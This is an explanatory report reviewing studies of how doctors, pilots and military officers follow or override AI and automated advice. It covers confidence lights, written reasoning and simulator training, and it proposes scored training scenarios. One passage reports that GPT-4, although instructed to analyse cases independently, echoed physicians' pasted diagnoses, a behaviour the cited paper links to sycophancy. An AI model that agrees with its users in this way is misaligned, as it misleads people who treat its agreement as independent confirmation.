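Operators in the third trial trusted the tools more as they used them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was skeptical at first, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team something to build on. A count of accepted and rejected plans would leave out much of what these operators contributed, as a similar count would for the critical care physicians who adjusted poor sepsis recommendations.

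### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the four studies of how people respond to AI. It omits DASH because DASH's published results are about the quality of plans.

| Study | What people did | Could they check the AI? | Was there a right answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Identified aircraft, then kept or changed their answer | Yes, in the easier rounds | Yes | Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians |
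| Dobos and colleagues | Decided whether to shoot | Yes, by looking | Yes | AI captions had no detectable effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Approved or refused strikes | Partly, when they had source data | None reported | Less approval for AI intelligence, until people saw more detail |
| Lushenko | Rated their trust in a described system | No | No | Trust depended mostly on civilian deaths |

The two studies disagree partly because they define algorithm aversion differently. In the West Point study, a cadet who never changes her mind shows no automation bias and a great deal of algorithm aversion, even if she would ignore a human colleague just as stubbornly. In the Israeli study, people show aversion only if they treat the AI worse than a human source, so both results could be true of the same officer.

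The stakes probably matter as well. A survey participant who misidentifies an aircraft harms no one, but the Israeli personnel were considering strikes that would kill civilians, and they preferred human intelligence most strongly when the expected damage was greatest. However, an officer can accept that a building is a command post and still refuse to destroy it because families live next door. If she is more willing to refuse when a program found the target, she may doubt the program, or she may not want to be responsible for those deaths when the strike was based on its output.

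The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. In the harder aircraft rounds, participants switched more often, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and about 4 points after human advice, so the effect was not specific to AI. Those rounds combined less time with a more heavily obscured aircraft, and Horowitz and Kahn can't say which of the two made people rely more on advice. Time pressure matters in practice because, according to press reports, Israeli officers in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds.

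These results may depend mostly on whether people could check the advice. The Australian trainees could look at the object in the stranger's hand, and they ignored the captions. The Israeli personnel stopped favouring human intelligence once they could see some of the basis for a recommendation. If this pattern holds, the targeting officer will trust what she sees of the washing on the roof if she opens the video. She will depend on the program most for the phone data, where the mistake lies, because she cannot check that data herself.

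## Experiments on what the operator is shown, and when

The targeting officer can't check the phone data herself, but her screen could show her that it is a week old. Researchers can test whether a fact like that helps by giving everyone the same advice and varying what appears beside it. Ideally, they would then measure how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Many studies instead report easier measures, such as average accuracy or the number of overrides.

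### Naming the source

Disclosing whether advice comes from an AI or a human has the least experimental support as a way to improve decisions. The West Point cadets and the physicians reading chest X-rays responded to advice in much the same way under either label. Israeli personnel were warier of intelligence from an AI until they saw source data, but that doesn't show that they made better decisions.

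This is unsurprising, because a program's name appears on both its right and wrong recommendations. The name may change how willing an operator is to follow the program in general, but it gives her no reason to doubt one alert more than another. But these experiments always named a source, so they did not test whether a label keeps a doctor from mistaking a program's output for a colleague's finding.

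### A traffic light for doubtful advice

The best test of reliability disclosure is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026 as a follow-up to their trial of flawed ChatGPT advice. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numeric rating with a red, orange or green light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

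According to the trial's registry entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the mean of the three ratings sets the light's color. The light is red if the mean is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if the mean is 100%, and orange in between. GPT-5.1 is rating ChatGPT-5.1's advice, so only the other two ratings are outside opinions. The invented ratings below assume a benchmark accuracy of 80%.

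| Recommendation | Three ratings | Mean | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and two models doubt it | 95%, 40%, 30% | 55% | Red |
| Right | 95%, 92%, 89% | 92% | Orange |
| Wrong, and all three models share the error | 95%, 92%, 89% | 92% | Orange |
| Right or wrong, and all three models are certain | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

The physician can't tell the second row from the third. Oddly, the rule also gives a less accurate program fewer red lights. A mean rating of 85% turns the light red if the benchmark accuracy is 90%, but orange if it is 70%.

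Language models often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models frequently gave the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models were more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, older members of the model families that rated the advice in Qazi's trial. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

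Testing with planted errors may therefore make the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in practice. People wrote the mistakes in Qazi's trial, so the raters were not especially likely to make the same ones. On a ward, the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own, which other models are more likely to accept. For the man bleeding into his hip, all three raters would read the same record, which doesn't mention the drain, and could wrongly agree on sepsis because of that omission.

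The 7.6-point gain is also an average over all six vignettes. If it came entirely from the three with errors, the gain on those would average about 15 points, roughly half the drop in physicians' scores that flawed advice seems to have caused in the first trial. But some of the gain could have come from physicians accepting more of the sound advice. Because one group saw both the light and the benchmark score and the other saw neither, the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

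*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) describes a breast cancer study by Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan in which high confidence scores from the AI increased clinicians' trust but also led them to rely on it too much, which lowered their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and more cautious.

### Explaining the recommendation

The best-known experiment on basis disclosure had a discouraging result. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, such as one that leaned towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model. For the biased models, those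 parts were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. Biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without the heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The heat maps contained evidence of the bias, but few clinicians seem to have used it. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, and the clinician still has to work out that a highlighted bone means the model is responding to the patient's age.

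Highlighting has added little in newer work too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The increase from 87.7% to 88.5% was not statistically significant.

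Written reasons look more promising. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. The radiologists worked either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old model. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

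| What radiologists saw | Cases in which GPT-4's first answer was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 13 of 20 | +2.5 points (could be chance) |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points |

Radiologists shown GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those shown only its diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's errors. But part of the gain may have come from more accurate diagnoses. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when asked to reason in steps, which would have added five points to the score of radiologists who simply copied its answers. A cleaner experiment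 would hold the diagnoses fixed and vary only the explanation.

The list of five did surprisingly badly, given that the FDA's 2022 guidance treated lists as less likely than single answers to cause automation bias. This may be because GPT-4's first choice was wrong more often in that format. The list included the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, but the radiologists still had to pick it out.

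A single alternative can have a large effect. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) listened to 25 intensive-care physicians think aloud while treating four complicated sepsis patients, three of them with an AI display. Some displays showed a patient's unusual features or predicted risk, others showed what clinicians had done for similar patients, and one recommended a treatment. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered diuretics, compared with one of the six who didn't. Nine of those 12 gave them. One physician said they would otherwise probably have watched and waited.

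Physicians chose diuretics more often when the display mentioned them, regardless of what it said about them. This effect might help the doctor on the surgical ward, who could think of bleeding sooner if the alert included the word. But a designer who lists an option "for completeness" also nudges physicians toward it. The study was small and did not score the treatments, so it can't show whether the extra diuretics were a good idea.

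### Before or after the operator decides

If a doctor sees the AI's answer first, it may shape how she interprets everything else about the patient. The obvious remedy is to have her commit to a diagnosis beforehand. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders. Seventy American physicians worked through vignettes with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse each case independently, then compare its reasoning with the physician's. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering, while others answered first using ordinary reference works, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers.

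Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The difference could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part that most affects a patient. Those who saw it second had scored 75% with their own answers before consulting it, so some of their improvement may have come from taking a second look.

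These results don't show that doctors should see AI advice first. The AI alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided physicians, and the researchers planted no errors. Under those conditions, anything that gives the AI more influence will tend to raise scores. With a weaker program, or on cases where this one fails, the same influence would do harm. Even when physicians committed to an answer before consulting the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell afterward in 12 cases, though they rose in 52.

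Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation offers limited protection. Clinicians in the skin and gullet studies did this and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

The trial also found a problem with asking an AI for a second opinion. When GPT-4 had not seen the physician's answers, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's suggestions in 3% of a sample of cases. When the physician had pasted them in, it included all three in 48%, even though it was instructed to work independently. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), links this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A physician who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may only be reading her own view repeated. Software could prevent this by generating the AI's answer before it receives hers and hiding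 it until she has committed to her answer.

### Withholding advice

A program can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested this with emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. The two tasks were to predict at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and to predict at discharge which would return within 30 days. A second program, the auditor, hid predictions that it flagged as likely to be wrong or uncertain.

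The researchers took doctors' original decisions from the records and simulated how the doctors would respond to the AI. The simulated doctors always accepted a prediction for certain patients, such as the elderly or those with severe complaints, and accepted one in five predictions for everyone else. They changed a decision only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had. The table shows how well each arrangement distinguished patients who had the outcome from those who didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

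| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors shown every prediction | Doctors shown only what the auditor let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

The ranges cover three versions of the auditor. At discharge, where the doctors were more accurate than the AI, withholding some predictions worked better than showing them all, though the Boston doctors would have done better still with no AI. At triage, where the AI was more accurate, withholding predictions lost most of the AI's benefit. A hospital therefore has to know whether its doctors or its AI is more accurate at a task before it decides to withhold anything.

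If the sepsis program hides an uncertain alert, the doctor sees the same empty screen as for a healthy patient, which makes an omission error more likely. The simulation did not account for this risk. Brown and colleagues raise a related worry, that users who learn how the auditor works may trust whatever it lets through. A message such as "no reliable prediction for this patient" would at least distinguish an uncertain prediction from an all-clear.

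The operator's confidence also matters. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about an experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed 78% of them, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average because they gave its advice too little weight. Advice helped most when the AI was confident and the radiologist was not, and uncertain advice did harm. Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, leaving the rest to clinicians, and showing them its advice only when they are unsure. Clinicians could then not override the AI when it was confident but wrong.

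### Letting people adjust advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast students' test scores and let them choose between using their own forecasts and an algorithm's. About a third chose the algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. The second group also forecast more accurately as a result. Tighter limits on the adjustment made people only slightly less likely to choose the algorithm, which suggests that they wanted some control but didn't need much.

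Allowing people to make only small adjustments to a forecast is a remedy for algorithm aversion. It does much less for automation bias, because the limit that keeps people from spoiling a good forecast also keeps them from fixing a terrible one. The critical care physicians who improved poor sepsis recommendations by changing the doses had no such limit. If a hospital gave doctors a slider with a narrow range to make them accept a program more readily, they might be satisfied with it but no longer able to make important corrections.

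### When fewer overrides mean nothing

Yu and colleagues report that a system built around confidence scores cut overrides of AI diagnoses from 87.64% to 33.29% in 6,689 heart and circulatory cases taken from old hospital records. No clinician accepted or rejected the diagnoses, and a formula decided which ones counted as overridden. The result therefore doesn't show that clinicians learned to trust a better-explained program, though the paper often describes it that way.

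The formula combined three scores: the language model's stated confidence, the similarity of its diagnosis to the one in the patient's record, and the length of its answer. A total below a set threshold counted as an override. The override rate fell as the researchers tuned the system, including the thresholds. Doctors could not use this formula on a ward because it requires the correct diagnosis.

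The rule can also accept a wrong diagnosis that the model states with confidence. When the model rated its own explanation as highly transparent, confidence had a weight of 0.5, similarity 0.3 and length 0.2, and the threshold was 0.55. A diagnosis with the maximum confidence score of 1, a similarity of only 0.1 and the lower length score of 0.7 would pass with a total of 0.5 + 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.67. The low override rate for the most confident diagnoses, 1.7%, is therefore largely a result of how the rule calculates the score.

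A fall in real clinicians' overrides could be just as misleading. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A doctor rejects 60 of the wrong ones and 40 of the right ones. If her corrections are sound, she makes 80 mistakes, because she accepts 40 wrong recommendations and rejects 40 right ones. The hospital then adds a confidence score that makes every recommendation look more convincing, and she rejects only 10 wrong ones and 10 right ones. Her overrides fall from 100 to 20, but her mistakes rise from 80 to 100.

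### The facts worth showing

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed trials of clinicians working with language models and recommended interfaces that show uncertainty and help people check the output. They also called the evidence highly uncertain. The 31 facts on an HTI-1 model card would not fit beside an alert, but the experiments support a few short items:

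- How reliable the advice is in this case. A benchmark score and a case-specific warning together raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points in Qazi's trial. The warning should draw on something other than models that are likely to share the error, such as the program's record with similar patients.
- The reasons for the recommendation, in words. Step-by-step reasoning beat a bare diagnosis by 7.2 points among radiologists, while heat maps barely helped. Adding the age of the data and any important gaps is a reasonable extension, but these experiments did not test it.
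- One serious alternative. A mere mention of diuretics led 12 of 19 physicians to consider them, and a list of five diagnoses did little for radiologists.
- Whether the program has withheld a prediction. In Brown's simulation, hiding poor predictions helped when doctors were better than the AI, but a doctor needs to know that an empty screen is not an all-clear.
- Whether the AI saw the operator's answer first. GPT-4 repeated all of a physician's diagnoses far more often when it had.

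The last two apply only in some cases. For the man on the surgical ward, the display could be as short as this: "Sepsis program: possible sepsis. About 1 in 10 of these alerts is correct in patients just out of surgery. Based on pulse, blood pressure and white cell count at 1:40 a.m. No data on wound drain. Bleeding can cause the same readings."

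## Simulator studies of training people to depart from automated advice

Even with that display, the doctor on the surgical ward might give only the antibiotics. She may never have seen the program make a mistake, may not know which findings distinguish a bleed from sepsis, or may recognize the bleed but be unsure what to do first.

Training can address each of these problems, but each requires a different lesson. People need to learn that the system can fail, how to check it, and how to adapt its plan to unusual circumstances. A doctor who has learned only that the program can fail may distrust even its correct alerts. If she also knows how to check an alert, she can tell which ones to distrust, but she still needs practice treating patients who don't fit the program's plan.

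A simulator suits all three lessons because an instructor decides what goes wrong and when. Suppose a prescribing program gives dangerous advice once in 200 orders, and a doctor places 20 orders a week. She will get a dangerous recommendation about every ten weeks, and she may never find out. An instructor can stage three in an afternoon, give every trainee the same ones, let a bad decision show its full consequences without hurting anyone, and repeat the exercise.

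A simulator can also supply evidence that a written case leaves out. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on their aircraft. When the automated advice was wrong, pilots tended to follow it even though the motion they felt contradicted it.

### Practice with an aid that fails

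Elin Bahner and Dietrich Manzey of the Berlin Institute of Technology ran two experiments, with different co-authors, on teaching people that an automated system can fail. Participants supervised a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm, named the fault and listed the steps to repair it. Participants could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but had to click on each reading to see it.

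In the first experiment, which had 24 participants, one group saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while the other was only warned that the aid could fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but the experiment did not show that it was less likely to follow a wrong one. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants made this commission error. That is five people, too few for a reliable comparison between the groups. The extra checking was confined to diagnoses. While the aid was silent, both groups looked at the instruments about equally often.

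In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then used missed alarms in training instead of wrong diagnoses. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who ignored the instructions. All the students first learned to diagnose faults by hand, and all heard the warning. The aid detected all ten training faults for one group but missed two for the other. The experimenter afterwards told the second group how well they had detected the faults.

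The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Only warned | Met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
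| Share of relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors. The students had probably learned from the missed alarms that the absence of an alarm did not mean all was well, so they kept checking the instruments. But every diagnosis they had seen in training was correct, so they had no reason to distrust the aid's diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues see this as a sign that people can judge the functions of one device separately, which is useful if the functions differ in reliability.

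A hospital course therefore has to stage each kind of failure. If its simulated patients all have sepsis that the program missed, the doctor may learn to examine patients who have no alert. That wouldn't help the man bleeding into his hip, because he has an alert and it is wrong.

After missing one fault, the group that was only warned did almost as well as the trained group. So the training's main benefit was preventing that first omission error, which is harmless in a simulator but could delay a patient's treatment by hours on a ward.

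### Does meeting one wrong diagnosis protect people?

In a 2010 review of research on automation bias, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. An experiment from the same year gives some reason for more optimism.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students use a similar life-support simulation. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave everyone either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Only two of the 44 students who had seen an early error followed the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't (20.4%).

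This fits the earlier finding that people learn about the particular failure they encounter. Here, they encountered wrong diagnoses and became better at catching them.

It doesn't refute the review either, since the error became much less common but two students still made it. The students also saw the aid's first mistake during the test session, two hours or less before the second. A doctor might go months between taking a course and seeing her first wrong alert, and nobody tested the students again weeks later. Their trust in the aid had partly recovered after 15 correct diagnoses, although they still checked it more carefully than students who had not seen it fail.

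Eleven students in all followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them seemed to have taken in little of what they saw. The fifth apparently understood that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway.

Telling people to check more would help only the first six. The four who looked without taking anything in might do better if an instructor made them say beforehand what each reading should show if the diagnosis were wrong. For example, a doctor could ask what she would expect to find in the wound drain if the patient were bleeding, then look. Someone who sees the contradiction and still defers to the program needs to learn when one strong piece of evidence outweighs a program's general record. Reichenbach and colleagues did not test these remedies.

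Classroom teaching about AI has even less evidence behind it. In Qazi's first trial, flawed advice still misled physicians who had been trained in AI, and the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

### Finding the fault and adapting the plan

Some pilot training lets pilots work out for themselves what has failed and what they can still use. *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (Van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with 45 Dutch pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engined aircraft.

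The aircraft's autopilot had several modes, from holding the nose at its current angle to following a complete flight plan. Each mode depended on certain sensors. If the airspeed sensor failed, for example, the pilot could no longer rely on the mode that climbs at a chosen airspeed, but could still use the one that holds a chosen rate of climb. Van Leeuwen and colleagues told the pilots to keep as much of the autopilot working as possible, so the task was closer to adapting automated advice than to rejecting it.

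All the pilots had two hours of training, including five failures that they practised twice each. The groups differed only in the first attempt at each failure:

- The control group heard in advance what would fail and how to respond.
- The unguided group had to find the fault and a solution alone.
- The guided group also had to find them, but got two hints, such as "Can we find out at which heading we are currently flying?"

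Everyone learned the solution before the second attempt. The pilots then took a test with four new failures and two they had practised. The guided group diagnosed 74.3% of the failures correctly, compared with 51.4% for the unguided group and 48.6% for the controls.

The results for choosing autopilot modes were less clear. The unguided group found the best remaining modes significantly faster than the controls, averaging about two minutes instead of two and a half. The guided group was also faster than the controls, but the difference fell just short of the study's threshold for significance. These times exclude pilots who never found the best modes, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many scenarios they solved. Guided exploration made pilots better at saying what was wrong, but the study doesn't show that it made them more likely to find the best modes.

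The three groups also scored about the same on a multiple-choice test of how the autopilot worked. A hospital that assessed its training with an online quiz could miss this kind of benefit.

Four of the same researchers had earlier tested the effect of varied and unpredictable practice on 20 airline pilots. The pilots were split into two groups, and both practised handling engine and rudder failures. For one group, the failures came in blocks of the same kind, with warning and little variation. For the other, the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing, and the pilots knew only that something would go wrong. All the pilots then flew a circuit in which one engine lost power and the rudder lost most of its effect. They had practised each failure separately, but had not practised landing with both.

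Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Yet the pilots with varied practice had taken longer to identify the failures during training, so judging the two courses by how smoothly practice went would have favored the less effective one.

Both flying experiments were small and tested pilots soon after training. In the second, pilots flew a damaged aircraft and had no automated advice to reject, but it is still relevant to the doctor. If she has practised only with a hip patient who is bleeding and whose alert says sepsis, she may just learn to answer "bleeding". If the next practice patient has a clot in the lung and the one after that really has sepsis, she has to work out each time which findings, if any, the program has missed.

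### Simulated wards and headquarters

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) is a good simulator study of how physicians respond to dangerous AI advice, though it did not test training. The 38 physicians each worked in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each treated six patients with sepsis, choosing doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise their choice. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation, a role known as being on the loop.

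The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves and made two of them unsafe, with far too much or too little of a treatment. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe ones, they either stopped the recommendation or asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

That is a better record than in most of the vignette experiments, but the task was easier in some ways. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody hurried the physicians, and they knew that the AI had never been tested on current patients. If only 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who behaved this way would stop about 42 unsafe ones and 276 safe ones (29% of the 950 safe recommendations). Stopping a safe recommendation isn't always a mistake, since the physician's own dose may be just as good, but hundreds of unnecessary interruptions would take time and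 cancel much of the AI's benefit.

Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half the physicians, showed that they spent more time looking at the AI's screen after an unsafe recommendation, but no more time looking at its explanations, the patient's monitor or the chart. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that physicians did not try to find out why the advice was unsafe. They may not have needed to, because they had just examined the patient and could see that the dose was absurd. A training scenario with a subtler error would make them check the patient again.

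The study also shows how colleagues can be part of the training. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and let an unsafe recommendation through. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), and a training course should count that as a sensible response to doubt. For the hip patient, the instructor could reverse the nurse's role by giving her the missing information.

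Cheaper simulators are becoming practical. In the Spanish study by Cusacovich and colleagues, family doctors working from home interviewed patients played by a language model with a voice interface. The model mentioned a symptom only if the doctor asked about it. This is useful for teaching people to check for missing information. But the doctors had only a 30-minute introduction to the interface, and the study did not examine whether practice made them better at catching the assistant's errors.

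Military exercises could give commanders the same kind of practice, but neither the Air Force's DASH trials nor the West Point study tested whether such practice helps people catch bad advice.

None of these training experiments followed participants into their jobs. The Berlin participants did not supervise real spacecraft, and the pilots were tested in the same simulator they had trained in. No study has measured whether such training leads doctors or officers to reject more wrong advice on the job without also rejecting more correct advice.

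### Building a scenario

A study at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR shows how a simulator scenario can make a failure hard but possible to find. *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014) tested ten airline crews with a fuel leak over the Atlantic in a simulator set up as an Airbus A330. The aircraft's automatic fuel management was also failing, which obscured the leak, so the crews had to work out for themselves where the fuel was going.

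Mohrmann and colleagues invited the pilots to an "observation study" without revealing its purpose, and added a harmless hydraulic fault so that the fuel system would not stand out. They set the fuel leak at 1.5 kilograms a second, which would worry a crew that noticed it but still leave several airports within reach. Every session followed the same course up to a certain event, after which crews could make different decisions. The researchers found that crews did better when they knew the fuel system and its procedures well and had a suitable level of trust in the automation. The study compared existing crews, so it doesn't show that teaching those things would have the same effect.

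The same method would work for the surgical ward. In an invented scenario, the doctor starts her shift with four simulated patients, including the man with the new hip, whose drain held very little blood at the evening handover. At 1:40 a.m. the program flags sepsis and recommends antibiotics within the hour. Five minutes later, the instructor pumps red fluid into the drain. The program has no information about the drain, and the nurse mentions it only if the doctor asks about the wound or comes to the bedside.

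If the doctor orders a blood test for anemia, the first result is nearly normal. This is realistic, because in a fresh bleed the patient loses red cells and fluid together, so the concentration of red cells takes time to fall. A doctor who relied on that test alone would wrongly rule out the bleed.

The right response is to call the surgeon, start replacing the lost blood and look for infection at the same time. The serious mistake is to give antibiotics without looking for another cause. A panel of experienced clinicians should decide beforehand whether adding antibiotics to the right response is acceptable. It probably is, since one unnecessary dose does much less harm than an untreated bleed.

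In the debrief, the instructor asks the doctor what she believed at each point before telling her the answer. They then go through a log of what she read, whom she asked and when. The most useful question is probably which of her checks used information the program didn't have. If she missed the bleed, the instructor asks, "What could be lowering his blood pressure that the program can't detect?" and she repeats the case with that hint, as the guided pilots did. She then treats a different patient, so that she can't simply repeat the answer.

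In a scenario for commanders, a battalion commander could have to get 40 trucks of ammunition and fuel to a forward unit by dawn. A planning program recommends the shortest route, which crosses a river bridge. During the night, an engineer patrol radios that one of the bridge's supports has cracked and the bridge can now carry no more than 20 tonnes at a time. A watch officer writes this down, but nobody enters it in the program, which still has last week's survey. The ammunition trucks weigh 15 tonnes each and the fuel trucks 30.

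The commander should keep part of the plan. The ammunition trucks can cross the bridge one at a time, while the fuel trucks take a longer road and the commander warns the waiting unit that they will arrive two hours late. Approving the plan unchanged could put a fuel truck in the river, and cancelling the convoy would leave the unit without ammunition at dawn. The debrief should therefore cover how the commander heard about the bridge, whether anyone confirmed the report, and why the commander kept or abandoned each part of the plan.

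### Counting wrong overrides

If every scenario contains a faulty recommendation, trainees will soon learn to reject whatever the program proposes. Each scenario therefore needs a similar one in which the program is right. On the ward, a second hip patient has the same pulse and blood pressure as the first, but has a hot, weeping wound and only a little blood in the drain, as most patients do after surgery. In the second convoy exercise, the radio report is about another bridge ten kilometres upstream, which the commander would learn by asking for the bridge's map position.

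| Scenario | Right response | Mistake to count |
|---|---|---|
| **Ward, program wrong** | Call the surgeon and treat the bleed | Treat only for sepsis |
| **Ward, program right** | Give antibiotics within the hour | Delay them to search for a bleed |
| **Convoy, program wrong** | Send the fuel by the longer road | Approve the whole route, or cancel the convoy |
| **Convoy, program right** | Send every truck over the bridge | Divert trucks because of the other bridge |

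A NASA experiment used a score that takes both kinds of mistake into account. Marquez and Ramirez, in *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, asked ten pilots to land a simulated spacecraft on the Moon and report any failure of its thrusters or radar. A hit meant correctly diagnosing a real failure, and a false alarm meant reporting one that didn't exist. From these they calculated each pilot's sensitivity, called d′ ("d prime"):

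d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate).

Z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who reports failures at random has a d′ of zero, however many they catch.

If stopping unsafe advice counts as a hit and stopping safe advice as a false alarm, the formula gives the intensive-care physicians as a group a d′ of Z(0.83) − Z(0.29), or about 1.5. Suppose a course led them to stop 94% of the unsafe advice but also 52% of the safe advice. Their d′ would still be about 1.5, so the course would have made them more suspicious but no better at telling safe advice from unsafe. A hospital that counted only the errors they caught would still consider the course a success.

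The formula works poorly for a single trainee who has seen only a few cases, because catching two errors out of two gives a hit rate of 100%, for which Z is infinite. A weighted count is more practical. Suppose a test has ten cases and the program is wrong in two. One doctor catches both errors but rejects four of the eight right recommendations. Another catches one error and accepts the other nine recommendations. The first made four mistakes and the second made one, but if the panel judges that missing a bleed is five times as harmful as delaying antibiotics, the first doctor's score is 4, slightly better than the second's 5. The panel needs to set these weights before anyone takes the test.

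It is harder to decide how often the program should fail in a course. In the NASA experiment, five pilots met failures in 24 of their 32 landings and the other five in only eight. The pilots who met more failures were better at detecting and diagnosing them. However, the groups were tiny, and the failures were in the spacecraft, not in the automation, which never made an error. Still, frequent failures give people more practice, and a course that copied a good program's error rate would include hardly any failures.

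Trainees may go back to work expecting the program to be wrong most of the time. To prevent this, a course could begin with many failures, then make them rarer and tell trainees how often the real program errs. The final test could come some weeks later and include a failure they had never practised, among many more cases in which following the advice is correct.

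## What hospital records show about overrides

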